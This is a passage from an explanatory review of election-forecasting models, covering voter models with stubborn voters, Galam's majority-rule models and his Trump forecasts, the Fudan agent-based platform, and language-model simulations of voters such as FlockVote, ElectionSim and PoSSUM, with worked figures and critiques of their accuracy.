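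The simulated electorate has 100 people, so each person represents one percentage point. Each free voter copies someone about once a year. To forecast the Democratic share, Vendeville and colleagues treat everyone else as a single opposing side. They test every possible combination of stubborn voters on the two sides and keep the one that makes the whole sequence of past results most likely. They then start the model at the last result, run it for four years and use the average outcome as the forecast. They calculate the Republican share separately.

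The average outcome follows from the derivation above. The gap between current support and the long-run share L shrinks at a constant rate, so after t years

forecast = L + (last result − L) × exp(−(z₁ + z₂)t/99).

For the Democrats in 2016, the estimates were 14 stubborn supporters and 16 stubborn opponents, so L is 14/30, or 46.7%. Barack Obama had won 51% in 2012, which is 4.3 points above L. Over four years the exponential factor is about 0.30, so the forecast is 46.7 + 0.30 × 4.3, or just under 48.0%. Hillary Clinton won 48%, to the nearest whole number. The error of 0.04 points was the smallest for any of the American forecasts.

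Even so, the model put the wrong party ahead in the popular vote in both 2016 and 2020. The Republican estimates for 2016 were 16 stubborn supporters and 17 opponents, and the same formula gives Donald Trump 48.1%, a lead of about 0.1 points. Hillary Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 points. For 2020, the published estimates imply 47.1% for Joe Biden and 47.9% for Trump, but Biden won by about 4.5 points.

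From 1940 onward, the average error was 4.83 points on the Democratic share of the vote and 4.27 on the Republican share, so errors on the margin can be almost twice as large. The winner of the popular vote led by an average of only about 3 points in the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. Vendeville and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't accurate enough to forecast reliably, and cite a recommendation that the average error should be no more than 1 or 2 points.

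They also compared the model with the simplest possible rule, which is to predict that each party will repeat its last result. Over both countries, the rule missed by 5.03 points on average and the model by 4.74. However, the model improved on the rule only in American elections. Applied to the official results, the rule misses by about 5.9 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where the model's average error was 4.9.

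The American improvement doesn't seem to come from modelling how people copy one another. The formula blends the last result with a long-run share, and by 2016 it gave the last result a weight of about 30%. A forecaster could make a similar blend directly from the election results:

| Forecast of each party's share, 1940–2016 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Same as the last election | 5.9 points |
| Average of all earlier elections since 1912 | 4.9 points |
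| 30% last election, 70% average of earlier elections | 4.6 points |
| Voter model with stubborn voters | 4.6 points |

The simple blend does as well as the model. Its 30% weight comes from the model's estimates, so the two aren't completely independent, but the blend needs no assumption about who influences whom. Both methods benefit because landslides are usually followed by closer elections.

Vendeville and colleagues consider the numbers of stubborn voters useful as estimates of how many votes each party can count on. But these estimates depend on the choice to simulate 100 people. With 30 stubborn voters out of 100, the model's results have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. With the same stubborn share in an electorate of 1,000, the standard deviation is only about 2.4 points, so a larger simulated electorate would need a much smaller stubborn share to reproduce the real swings.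 The 14% figure for loyal Democrats is therefore not an estimate of the share of real Americans who always vote Democratic.

### How polls could enter a voter model

Vendeville and colleagues suggest adding polls taken between elections. The simplest way would be to start the model from the latest poll instead of the last election result. With their 2016 estimates, the model would forecast 50.4% for a Democrat polling at 51% six months before the vote, and 50.8% for one polling at 51% two months before. These forecasts differ from the polls by only a few tenths of a point, much less than the usual polling error. The model would draw the polls toward the long-run share, much as Linzer's statistical model draws them toward a fundamentals forecast.

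Polls could also improve the estimates of the numbers of stubborn people, since there are hundreds of polls for every presidential election, but the modellers would have to allow for sampling error. If one poll has a candidate at 48% and the next at 51%, the current method would treat the full 3-point difference as people changing their minds, although two polls of 800 people can easily differ that much by chance. The data assimilation methods described earlier could separate sampling error from real changes of opinion by assigning each poll its own error.

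*Time scales in the dynamics of political opinions and the voter model* (Meyer and Metzler, 2024) treats polls as a series of measurements over months and years, and uses voter models with stubborn voters to describe how the series behaves. *Delayed interactions in the noisy voter model through the periodic polling mechanism* (Kononovicius, Astrauskas and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates voters who respond to the latest published poll rather than copying individuals. When polls are frequent, this model behaves almost like the ordinary noisy voter model, but when they are far apart, support starts to swing back and forth. The paper offers a theory of how polls might affect voters and doesn't fit it to real polls.

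No voter model fitted to United States election polls seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Related work from those years has other aims. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, study theoretically when a majority of voters who influence one another will choose the better of two options. Buzás and Szilva (2025), in *The charm of independent voters*, simulate independents as people willing to listen to a wider range of opinions, and leave calibration with voting data to later models. Vendeville's *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) uses stubborn voters to infer French Twitter users' political leanings rather than to forecast a vote.

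*Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) is a later statistical study of the same kind of data. It uses the errors of the 2016 and 2020 polls to correct state polls from the week before the 2024 election. The corrected polls had the right winner in all 44 states that had polling data. The study is a back-test, since the analysis came after the election, and it does not model how voters influence one another.

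## Majority-rule and threshold models

In a threshold model, a person switches only when enough of their contacts hold the other view, whereas in a voter model one contact is enough to change a person's mind. *Opinion dynamics* describes a version of the threshold model in which two settings control how many people each voter consults and how many of them must agree before they have any influence.

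Suppose each voter consults four randomly chosen people and switches if at least three of them support the other party. If 60% of the electorate are Democrats, a Republican has a 47.5% chance of consulting three or four Democrats, but a Democrat has only a 17.9% chance of consulting three or four Republicans. If everyone updates once, the Democrats gain 19.0% of the electorate and lose 10.8%, so they rise from 60% to about 68%. A threshold therefore favours the larger party. The voter model's rule of copying one person at a time favours neither party, because the Democrats would gain and lose 24% of the electorate and stay at 60%.

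### Groups of four and the tipping point

The French physicist Serge Galam applies a similar idea to small groups. In his majority-rule model, people meet in randomly formed groups and everyone adopts their group's majority opinion. The groups then break up and new ones form. These meetings represent the lunches, coffee breaks and dinner parties where people discuss the news (Brazil, 2020, *The physics of public opinion*). Several people can change their minds at one meeting, whereas in most other majority models only one person can, according to *N-player game formulation of the majority-vote model of opinion dynamics* (2024).

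A group of four can split two against two. Galam assumes that the members are then in doubt and fall back on a prejudice they share, perhaps without knowing it. The whole group chooses candidate A with probability k and candidate B with probability 1 − k. If a share p of voters supports A, the share after one round of meetings is

p′ = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6kp²(1 − p)²

The first term is the chance that all four people in a group support A, and the second is the chance that three do. The third is the chance of a tie multiplied by the chance that it goes to A.

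If ties break evenly (k = ½), A needs more than 50% at the start to win. If every tie goes to A (k = 1), A needs only (5 − √13)/6, or 23.2%. Galam (2020), in *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?*, compares starting shares of 24% and 22%. Running the equation for eight rounds gives:

| Round | Start at 24% | Start at 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 15.2% |
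| 6 | 40.6% | 6.4% |
| 7 | 53.5% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 73.8% | 0.3% |

Support for A grows if it is above the tipping point of 23.2% and shrinks if it is below. If every tie goes against A, the tipping point is 76.8%. *Sociophysics* (Galam, 2008) reviews earlier work in which ties went to whoever was already in power. In one simulation, each committee in a hierarchy elected a member of the committee above it. Challengers with 76.07% support at the bottom lost the presidency, while those with 77.05% won it.

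The tipping point also depends on group size. Groups of three can't tie, so their tipping point is always 50%. Galam (2016), in *The Trump Phenomenon: An Explanation from Sociophysics*, calculated the tipping point for mixed sizes when all ties go to A. It is 15.3% with equal numbers of groups of one, two, three and four people, and adding groups of five raises it to 27.8%.

A candidate above the tipping point can still lose if the election comes before their support passes 50%. Galam told a Brazilian audience that one round might last from a few days to two weeks. A candidate starting at 24% needs seven rounds to pass 50%, which could therefore take from about three weeks to more than three months.

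### Stubborn voters and contrarians

The basic model amplifies leads much too fast for an American campaign. When ties break evenly, each round multiplies a small lead by about 1.5. A lead of 1 point becomes almost 8 points after five rounds and more than 50 after ten. *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections* (2024) notes that majority-rule models tend to produce large majorities, unlike many real elections.

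Adding stubborn voters slows the process down. Let a and b be the shares of the whole electorate who are stubborn supporters of A and B, and write q for 1 − p. The equation for groups of four becomes

p′ = p⁴ + 4p³q + 6kp²q² + a[q³ + 3(1 − k)pq²] − b[p³ + 3kp²q]

The first bracket is the chance that a stubborn supporter of A is in a group that chooses B. Under the original equation, that person would switch to B, so the new term adds them back. The second bracket makes the same correction for B.

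If ties break evenly and each candidate has 20% of the electorate as stubborn supporters, a small lead grows by only about 5% a round. Whoever starts ahead eventually settles at two thirds of the vote. Small changes in the stubborn shares can then decide the winner:

| Stubborn for A | Stubborn for B | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Whoever starts above 50% |
| 20.5% | 20% | A, if A starts above about 46% |
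| 21% | 20% | A, from any starting share |
| 20% | 21% | B, from any starting share |

With a one-point advantage in stubborn supporters, A no longer has to start above a tipping point to win. But if A starts at 45%, it would still need about 24 rounds to overtake B, which could take longer than the campaign. Brazil reports another case from Galam's work, in which a two-point advantage in stubborn supporters lowers the tipping point to about 17%.

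In *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, Galam (2025) studies contrarians, who leave each discussion with the opposite of the group's opinion. In groups of four where all ties go to opinion A, the tipping point disappears once about 5.5% of people are contrarians, and A then ends up with about 94% support from any starting share. If ties break evenly, the tipping point disappears at about 17% contrarians, and support then moves toward 50% for each side. Galam had earlier used contrarians to explain close results such as the 2000 contest between George W. Bush and Al Gore.

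Galam found that for most combinations of tie bias and share of contrarians, the eventual winner doesn't depend on who starts ahead. In those cases, a forecaster would have to predict the winner from these two settings rather than from a poll.

### What polls can supply

Galam's model takes only its starting share from polls. Galam estimated the tie bias and the numbers of stubborn voters himself, from his reading of the campaign. By contrast, the contagion modellers fitted their model's rates to months of polls, and Vendeville and colleagues estimated stubborn voters from past results. Galam suggested in his 2016 paper that a series of polls could also be used to estimate the number of rounds in a campaign, but his worked examples use invented numbers.

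The estimates would have to be very precise. In a model with groups of four and no stubborn voters, a candidate with 48% in the polls eventually wins if more than 52.7% of tied groups choose the candidate, and loses if fewer do. No standard poll question measures how tied groups of friends decide, so one analyst could reasonably choose 50% and another 55%.

Pollsters could at least ask people whether anything would change their vote. But if 20% of a sample of 800 say that nothing would, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points, which is larger than the 1-point difference that decides the election in the table above.

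Mirta Galesic, a social psychologist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Brazil that physicists had designed many opinion models without using measurements of real social groups. Galesic and the physicist Daniel Stein tested different rules on surveys of 80 students in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dormitory. A majority rule worked best for habits such as exercise and diet. On scientific questions, the students were more likely to follow someone they considered an expert. A rule that fits one subject may therefore fail on another, but Galam's model applies the same rule to every discussion of an election.

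Galesic has also used information about voters' contacts in forecasting, without a tipping point. For the 2018 midterms, she asked people how they would vote and how others in their social circle would vote. A forecast that included the answers about social circles gave Democrats a 9-point lead, compared with 12 points from people's own intentions alone. The actual lead was 8.6 points. Data on social contacts can therefore be collected in surveys and may improve a forecast, though this is only one election.

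### Trump's provocations and the 2016 election

Galam's paper on Donald Trump is dated 22 August 2016, a month after the Republican nomination and 11 weeks before the election. Most poll-based forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton. Much of the paper explains the nomination after the fact, although Galam says he predicted it with the model that spring, in talks at two American universities.

Galam argues that Trump's candidacy at first conflicted with voters' prevailing beliefs, so tied groups would decide against him. When Trump then said something shocking, many supporters left him in outrage, but the statement also awakened what Galam calls "frozen prejudices," which people hold without consciously accepting them. The outrage started arguments everywhere. Where a group was evenly split, the awakened prejudice now decided the matter in Trump's favour, changing k from 0 to 1 in the model, even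 though nobody had to endorse what he said.

Galam illustrates this with groups of one to four people, with equal numbers of each size. Trump starts with 65% support, which falls to 39.7% after three rounds because ties go against him. The shocking statement cuts his support to 16% but lowers the tipping point from 84.7% to 15.3%. His support then rises, slowly at first and then faster, and passes 50% about 18 rounds later, which would be four months at one round a week.

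The recovery depends on how many supporters the statement drives away. In Galam's example with a different mix of group sizes, Trump wins if his support falls to 16.4% but loses if it falls to 16.2%. Galam warns against treating any of these numbers as precise predictions and says only the trends matter.

Galam considered a Trump victory in November plausible despite the polls, but only if Trump awakened prejudices that Democrats and Republicans shared. Trump had won the nomination by provoking prejudices common among Republicans. If he continued in the same way, k would rise only to about one half and he would lose. He would also lose if he became more respectable.

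This makes the forecast hard to score. Galam called it falsifiable, but the 2016 paper gives no way to measure, before the vote, whether Trump had found the right prejudices. A Trump loss would have fit the model equally well. In the abstract of his 2020 paper, Galam writes that he predicted Trump's victory "against all odds." Elsewhere in that paper he says that, strictly speaking, he had identified a winning strategy, not predicted the victory, which is a better description of the 2016 paper.

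The 2016 paper also doesn't model the Electoral College. In its model, the candidate who gets more than half the votes wins, but Trump won the election while losing the popular vote. Galam later told Brazil that Trump failed to win every state because his support wasn't above the tipping point everywhere. But Trump would have lost California and won Wyoming under almost any theory of how voters think.

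Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can test Galam's model more directly. If the model is right, many voters should abandon a candidate after a provocation and return over the following weeks. The Xbox panel described earlier showed very little switching late in the 2012 campaign. The candidates that year were less provocative, but so little switching is hard to reconcile with a model in which most of a candidate's supporters can leave and come back.

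### The failed forecast of 2020

Galam's next forecast was much easier to score. In a paper posted in October 2020, he predicted that Trump would beat Joe Biden. Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232.

Galam added an explanation of the error when he revised the paper after the election. According to the abstract of a talk he gave in July 2021, he attributed the error to rough estimates of the proportions of stubborn voters and of the effect of prejudice. He considered the model robust because the result was tight; in his view, a massive Biden victory would have meant that the model lacked some important ingredient. *Deviations from the Majority* (2021) likewise describes the prediction as having failed "by a short margin."

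The Electoral College was close, since Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than a percentage point each. But this is weak support for this model in particular, because recent presidential elections have usually been close and almost any forecaster who picked the wrong candidate could call the result a near miss.

The election result also can't confirm Galam's diagnosis. A slightly lower tie bias for Trump, about one percentage point more stubborn Biden supporters, or a different mix of group sizes could each have reversed the forecast, and one election result isn't enough to tell which assumption was wrong.

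### Why a correct call says little

Near a tipping point, reasonable parameter estimates can produce either winner. If a forecaster sets them by judgement, the forecast may therefore reflect the forecaster's own opinion about the election. A correct forecast may then be due to the forecaster's political instinct and not to the equations.

*Deviations from the Majority* lists the French rejection of the European constitution in 2005, the Brexit vote and Trump's victory in 2016 as surprises that versions of Galam's model predicted. The French case is the strongest, because Galam warned before the referendum that public debate would turn voters against the constitution, and 55% rejected it.

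The Brexit claim rests on a 2004 statement that debates in most of the countries involved would create a "huge majority hostile to the European Union," even if large majorities were in favour at the start. Britain voted to leave 12 years later, with 51.9% of the vote. Spain and Luxembourg approved the European constitution in 2005. A general warning with no date or vote share has many chances to come true, and its failures are easy to overlook.

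Galam replies that the model improves through failed predictions. He had already argued in the 2016 paper, before either election result was known, that a hard science develops by making predictions, and that wrong ones help to build a reliable tool as much as successful ones do. He added that a Trump victory wouldn't prove the model right, nor would a defeat discredit the approach. He deserves credit for publishing a clear forecast in 2020 and acknowledging that it failed, which few modellers of opinion have risked.

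A failed forecast can help improve the model, though, only if modellers can tell from it what needs changing. They could if Galam published the tie bias, the stubborn shares and the length of a round before each election, along with a method for measuring them. A wrong forecast would then count against either the measurements or the equations, and a survey could check the measurements. When modellers choose these settings by judgement, they can fix any failure by choosing new ones.

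Later work has mostly added parameters. By 2020 Galam and the physicist Taksu Cheon had combined stubborn voters, contrarians, prejudices and group sizes into one equation. Brazil describes its possible outcomes as filling a six-dimensional space. *Deviations from the Majority* lets the chance of going against the group depend on the size of its majority. For groups of five, support can then stay constant at five levels, compared with at most three in Galam's model. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) continues the theoretical work on contrarians.

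### After 2020

Galam doesn't seem to have published a forecast for the 2024 presidential election. The 2025 paper on contrarians is dated four weeks before that vote, but it is purely theoretical and doesn't mention the race. *Opinion dynamics* lists the three-group model as a prediction of the 2024 result, but that model appeared after the election and has no majority or threshold rule.

Galam has come closest to fitting a model to election data in his work on Brazil. *After 2018 Bolsonaro victory, is a 2022 remake feasible?* (2021), which he co-wrote, reproduces the results of Brazilian presidential elections from 1989 to 2018 and a 2021 poll by varying a single parameter. A second version explains Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 victory by adding populists to the model. Matching one result per election is a weak test if the parameter can take a new value each time. Both versions fit the 2018 result,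 so that result provides little evidence for either explanation.

No one seems to have fitted a majority-rule or threshold model to polls of an American election and then used it for a live forecast. Galam published forecasts before the 2016 and 2020 votes, but the settings that determined their results didn't come from polls.

The majority-rule model should be easier to fit than the contagion model, which needs hundreds of rates. With groups of four, a modeller would have to estimate only the tie bias, the share of stubborn voters on each side and the length of a round. They could choose the values that best reproduce the national polls from January to August, run the equation to November, and publish the result.

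Such a fit would probably make the model predict much smaller swings. National polls in recent campaigns have usually moved by a few points over several months, so the fitted model would need enough stubborn voters to keep one candidate's lead from growing rapidly. Different combinations of settings could produce the same slow movement. If stubborn voters held the growth of a lead to 5% a round, a 2-point lead would become about 2.6 points after five rounds. That change is well within the usual polling error, so it would take many elections to tell whether it made the forecast more accurate than the polls alone.

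## Simulated electorates built from individual voters

In voter and majority-rule models, simulated people differ mainly in their opinions and in how stubbornly they hold them. Agent-based models also give each person characteristics, such as a job and a home state, and use a rule to turn these into a vote. In older versions, the modellers write this rule. Some modellers have more recently replaced it with a large language model such as GPT-4o, a program that has learned to produce plausible writing from vast amounts of text.

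### The Fudan platform

A team led by Shiping Tang at Fudan University in Shanghai began building a rule-based forecasting platform in 2015. *Forecasting elections with agent-based modeling* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform's five steps, none of which uses polls.

The first step is to collect data on past results, voters' demographics, the economy, the candidates and shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis.

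In the second step, the team works out how each demographic characteristic relates to the vote. There are too few past elections for a regression with many variables, so they run a separate one for each characteristic, for example regressing a party's vote share on voters' age. Each regression gives a "preference interval," which depends on the direction of the relationship and its p-value. The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least that strong if there were none.

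| Relationship with the party's vote | p-value of 0.15 or less | p-value above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2% to 5% | 0% to 2% |
| Negative | −5% to −2% | −2% to 0% |

The model adds together the intervals for each of a simulated voter's traits. Suppose being over 60 gives 2% to 5%, being a woman gives −2% to 0%, and working in manufacturing gives −5% to −2%. A woman over 60 who works in manufacturing then has a total interval of −5% to 3%. If the computer picks her preference evenly from that range, she has a 37.5% chance of a positive preference, and so of voting for the party. Anyone with a preference of exactly zero stays at home.

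The third step is to simulate past elections. The computer creates a population with the right mix of ages, jobs and other traits, has everyone vote, and averages the results of 100 runs. The team discards any model that misses the real result by more than 10 points.

In the fourth step, they add the effects of the economy and keep only models that come within 5 points. They then add the candidates' characteristics and any shocks, and tighten the limit to 2.5 points.

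The last step is to run the surviving models on the coming election, using projected demographics and the latest economic data. For November 2020, those data came from the second quarter, when GDP collapsed so sharply that Abramowitz left 2020 out of the Time for Change regression.

As Gao and colleagues describe it, the simulated voters don't influence one another, so the platform is an agent-based model without opinion dynamics. With enough runs, the party's average vote share approaches a figure that one could calculate without a simulation, by multiplying each group's share of the electorate by its chance of voting for the party and adding the results.

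The single-variable regressions are a weak basis for those chances. If a state's population aged while the state shifted toward Republicans, the regression would make every older voter more Republican, even if older and younger people had shifted toward Republicans equally. Gao and colleagues reply that the initial rules don't have to be accurate, because the screening removes models that fail to reproduce past results.

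### Six states in 2020

The team simulated the 2020 presidential election in April, July and September, but withheld the results until two days before the vote to avoid influencing it. They had the resources to model only six states. One set of models included voters' occupations, and the other used ethnicity instead. The table gives Donald Trump's simulated share of the two-party vote alongside his actual share as counted by mid-November.

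| State | Occupation models | Ethnicity models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 45.5% | 44.4% | 48.7% |
| Ohio | 50.8% | 50.9% | 54.1% |
| Pennsylvania | 48.0% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| Indiana | 51.7% | 53.6% | 58.2% |
| West Virginia | 61.7% | No forecast | 69.8% |
| Missouri | 55.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% |

The platform predicted the correct winner in all six states but underestimated Trump's vote share in each. The occupation models missed his share by an average of 4.2 points, an error of more than 8 points in the margin between the candidates. The team published a range for each forecast, and none of the 11 ranges contained the result.

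Gao and colleagues say their forecasts were more accurate than most polls. In the three closest states, they were about as accurate as the final polling averages. FiveThirtyEight's averages, converted to two-party shares, gave Trump about 46% in Michigan, 48% in Pennsylvania and 50% in Ohio. Coming that close by September is respectable for a model without polls. But a forecaster who assumed that each state would repeat its 2016 result would have missed Trump's share by only 1.4 points on average, though they would have picked the wrong winner in Michigan and Pennsylvania.

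The platform forecast Taiwan's January 2020 presidential election much more accurately. Its two sets of models missed the winner's vote share by 0.21 and 0.87 percentage points.

*US 2020 Presidential Election Forecasting Based on ABM Simulation* (2020), by Fudan University's Center for Complex Decision Analysis, also gave Joe Biden a 91% chance of winning the presidency. To calculate that figure, the team used polls for the states it hadn't simulated.

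### The risk of selecting lucky models

In Taiwan, 13 models in one set and 611 in the other passed the screening. A model can pass because it describes voters well or because its output was close to a few past election results by chance.

Suppose a model has no skill, and its errors in past elections are random with a standard deviation of 5 points. It will come within 2.5 points of any one result about 38% of the time. If it has to come that close in five elections, its chance of passing is about 0.8%, so about 80 of 10,000 such models would pass. With ten elections, fewer than one would pass on average. The screening therefore depends on how many past elections the models are tested against, and that number is small.

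Real candidate models also share data and rules, so if one fits the past by chance, many similar models will too. Agreement among the 611 models the team kept is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. Keeping only models that agree about the past also makes the range of forecasts too narrow. In the American forecasts, the ranges extended about 1 to 1.4 points on either side of the average, but the actual errors were up to 8 points.

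An error of 2.5 points on a candidate's share is an error of 5 points on the margin, so a model could meet even the strictest limit and still predict the wrong winner in a swing state like Pennsylvania.

The team could test the screening by selecting models using only the earlier elections, then checking whether those models predict the most recent election better than the rejected ones do. Their live forecasts are a stronger test, and they have published several since 2016, including forecasts for two US Senate races in 2018.

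### Voters played by language models

A language model can replace the preference intervals. The modeller describes a voter in words, adds information about the campaign, and asks the model how that person would vote.

*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated voter eight characteristics: state, race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion. The prompt, the text sent to the language model, contains this profile and short summaries of the candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. The model then gives three probabilities: voting for Trump, voting for Kamala Harris, and voting for someone else or not at all.

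The language model gave Trump 65%, Harris 30% and the third option 5% for a white Catholic man in Pennsylvania, aged 45 to 54, who worked in construction. It gave Trump 25%, Harris 65% and the third option 10% for a Black woman aged 25 to 34 who worked in finance. If these two were the whole electorate, Trump would have 45%, Harris 47.5% and the third option 7.5%. To forecast a state's result, Zhou and colleagues average the percentages for 1,000 such voters, drawn to match census data and a census of religion.

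Asking the language model for each person's probability of voting Democratic, rather than their likeliest choice, avoids a serious error. Suppose 70% of a state's voters belong to a group that votes 55% Democratic, and the other 30% to one that votes 40% Democratic. The true Democratic share is 50.5%. If the model gives only the likeliest choice for each person, everyone in the first group votes Democratic and everyone in the second votes Republican, so the simulated Democratic share is 70%.

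### ElectionSim and the 2020 election

Tang and others at Fudan also worked on *ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a language-model simulation whose voters are based on real Twitter accounts. They started with 171 million tweets from 2020 and, after filtering, kept about a million accounts that posted in English. They then used separate programs to infer each user's gender, age, race, ideology and party from the posts.

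Twitter users aren't typical voters, so Zhang and colleagues sampled accounts to match each state's electorate. They took the mix of ages, genders and races from the Census Bureau, and the mix of ideologies and parties from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey that interviewed 8,280 people before the 2020 election.

These sources give separate totals, such as the number of women and the number of Republicans, but the sampling requires counts for combinations, such as Republican women. Zhang and colleagues estimated these counts with iterative proportional fitting, which repeatedly rescales a table until its totals match the targets. For example, if a table of 100 voters has 50 women but the target is 52, the method multiplies the numbers of Democratic and Republican women by 52/50 and scales down the numbers of men. This changes the party totals, so the method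 rescales those next, then returns to the gender totals, and so on.

Matching the sample to each state's electorate improved accuracy the most. With the language model Qwen2.5-72B, a simulation using randomly chosen accounts predicted the right winner in 26 of 51 contests, with an average error of 38 points on a candidate's vote share. Matching the sample raised the number of correct winners to 43 and cut the error to 7.8 points. Adding the users' tweets to the prompts raised the number to 46 and cut the error to 7.1 points. The largest run, with about 300,000 voters, was right in 47 contests, including 12 of 15 battleground states, with an average error of 7.0 points.

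ElectionSim therefore relies heavily on survey data. The ANES asked people about their party during the same campaign, and party strongly predicts how people vote. In a separate test on individual ANES respondents, removing party from the profiles lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on voting questions from 80% to 75%. The survey also averages only about 160 respondents per state, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points on a party's share in a state.

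By comparison, a forecaster who predicted that every state would vote as it had in 2016 would have been right in 46 of the 51 contests.

### FlockVote and the swing states of 2024

FlockVote simulated the seven swing states of 2024. With its main language model, a version of Qwen-Max from April 2024, Trump won six of them and Harris won Nevada by 0.17 points. Trump actually won Nevada by about 3 points, but Zhou and colleagues describe the state as a near miss on the grounds that the real result was extremely close.

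They also tried eight other language models. For each one, the table shows how many of the seven swing states Trump won in the simulation and the simulated lead in Pennsylvania. In the actual election, Trump won all seven states and took Pennsylvania by 1.7 points. The simulated leads include people who were unlikely to vote.

| Language model | States for Trump | Lead in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
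| Qwen-Max, April 2024 | 6 | Trump by 4 |
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | 2 | Harris by 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | Trump by 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 7 | Trump by 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | Trump by 25 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7 | Trump by 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | Trump by 32 |
| Llama 3.2 | 7 | Trump by 43 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | Trump by 56 |

The six models with a perfect success rate were the least accurate on the margin, with errors of more than 20 points in Pennsylvania. Zhou and colleagues write that every model predicted a Trump win there, but their full results show Harris slightly ahead in one.

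The wording of the prompt mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Zhou and colleagues wrote eight versions of the campaign information for Pennsylvania, all meant to be neutral, and Harris's support ranged from 36.2% to 58.6% across them. The order of the candidates' names in the answer form could also reverse a vote. One simulated woman over 75 favoured Harris by 50% to 30% when Trump's name came first, and Trump by the same margin when Harris's name came first.

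Adding more simulated voters wouldn't solve this, because an error from the language model or the prompt affects every simulated voter, much as a shared polling error affects every poll. In Pennsylvania, the results stopped changing much after about 300 voters, but only because chance differences between samples had averaged out.

### Training data that include the result

Language models are trained on text written up to a cutoff date. If that text includes the election result, a simulation of the election can reproduce the result without predicting it, a problem researchers call data leakage. Removing the result from the prompt doesn't help, because the model has already been trained on it.

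ElectionSim was tested on the 2020 election, but all its language models had learned from text written after that election. Zhang and colleagues removed tweets from November 2020 onward but suspected that leakage had still affected some results. In the battleground states, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more accurate with no tweets than with the remaining ones. They suggest that, without dated tweets to indicate a time before the vote, the model may have drawn on information about the election.

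Leakage can also be indirect. After an election, newspapers and researchers publish detailed accounts of how each group voted. A language model trained on these accounts can give realistic answers for, say, Hispanic men in Texas, and the simulated totals will then be about right even if the model never retrieves the election result.

High correlations with past results are not very informative, because states vote so similarly from one election to the next. Verasight, a survey company, describes a 2024 study in which simulated voters reproduced the 2020 state results with a correlation above 0.9. The 2016 results also correlate with the 2020 results above 0.9.

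One way to avoid leakage is to use a language model released before the election. *General Decision Models* (2026) includes an ElectionSim run for 2024 with GPT-4o-mini, which came out that July. It predicted the right winner in 46 of 51 contests and 11 of 15 battleground states. The average error on Harris's share was 3.1 points, with an average bias of 2.3 points in her favour. This suggests that ElectionSim's success with 2020 wasn't all due to leakage. However, predicting the 2020 winner in each contest would have been right in 45. A newer model built to simulate decisions was right in 47 contests in the same test, but its average error was 6.5 points.

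Modellers who use an old language model can still know the election result. FlockVote's main model also came out before the 2024 election, but the paper appeared in December 2025. Zhou and colleagues say they chose a Chinese model to reduce the effect of American political bias, and call their choice of version "fortuitous." In October 2024, a forecaster would have had no obvious way to tell which of these nine models to trust. Polls also influenced the design, since the team included religion partly because it brought the simulated results closer to polls from September 2024.

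### A live forecast in 2024

Roberto Cerina and Raymond Duch published live estimates throughout the last months of the 2024 campaign. Their method, PoSSUM, uses a language model to infer how real people would vote, based on their posts on X, formerly Twitter.

In *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), a program collects people who have recently posted about the candidates, along with others who posted about topics popular at the time, so that the sample isn't made up only of political enthusiasts. A language model removes bots, organisations and people outside the United States. It then estimates each remaining user's age, sex, ethnicity, income, 2020 vote and 2024 choice from their profile and posts.

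Cerina used multilevel regression and post-stratification to correct for the unrepresentative mix of people who use X. A statistical model estimates support among each type of person, such as white women aged 25 to 34 in Ohio who voted for Biden. The method then weights each estimate by the number of such people in the state. A survey of 60,000 people provided the information on how each type had voted in 2020. The model also uses each state's 2020 result.

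The language model's training data ended in October 2023, before Harris became a candidate, so it could not have included the election result. The last of five polls, from 17 to 26 October 2024, used just over 1,000 people. It gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and predicted the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada.

PoSSUM's typical error on the margin was about 3 points in the seven swing states and 7.3 points overall. In the states that PoSSUM and each pollster both covered, its typical error was 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's and 0.5 points smaller than that of the *New York Times* and Siena College, but 1.4 points larger than Emerson's and 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's. PoSSUM's 90% intervals were much too narrow, containing only 61% of the results.

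This is the best live result for any of the simulations with language models, but much of the success rate came from the 2020 results. PoSSUM estimated a national shift of 2.5 points toward Trump since 2020, while the actual shift was 5.9 points. Adding 2.5 points to Trump's 2020 margin in every state would also have given 50 correct winners, with Michigan wrong instead of Nevada.

PoSSUM made one of its largest errors on Hispanic voters, estimating that they had moved only 1.1 points toward Republicans since 2020, while other polls showed a shift of 18.9 points. Cerina suggests that the language model relied on stereotypes and may have classified many conservative Hispanic users as white. PoSSUM also greatly overstated support for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Cornel West.

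PoSSUM gathers new information during a campaign, which a simulation with invented voters may not do. *ai polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's site, argues that such simulations can't replace polls because they are models and produce no new data. In principle, PoSSUM could detect a change in opinion from what people post. Cerina compared changes in its estimates over the campaign with changes in the polling average, but five small samples were too few to show clearly whether it does.

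### Simulated voters in the 2026 midterms

Cerina and Duch returned to invented voters for the 2026 House elections. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated person a biography, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The language model went through the stages of answering a survey question, then gave whether the person would probably vote and for whom. The simulation covered one week of the campaign.

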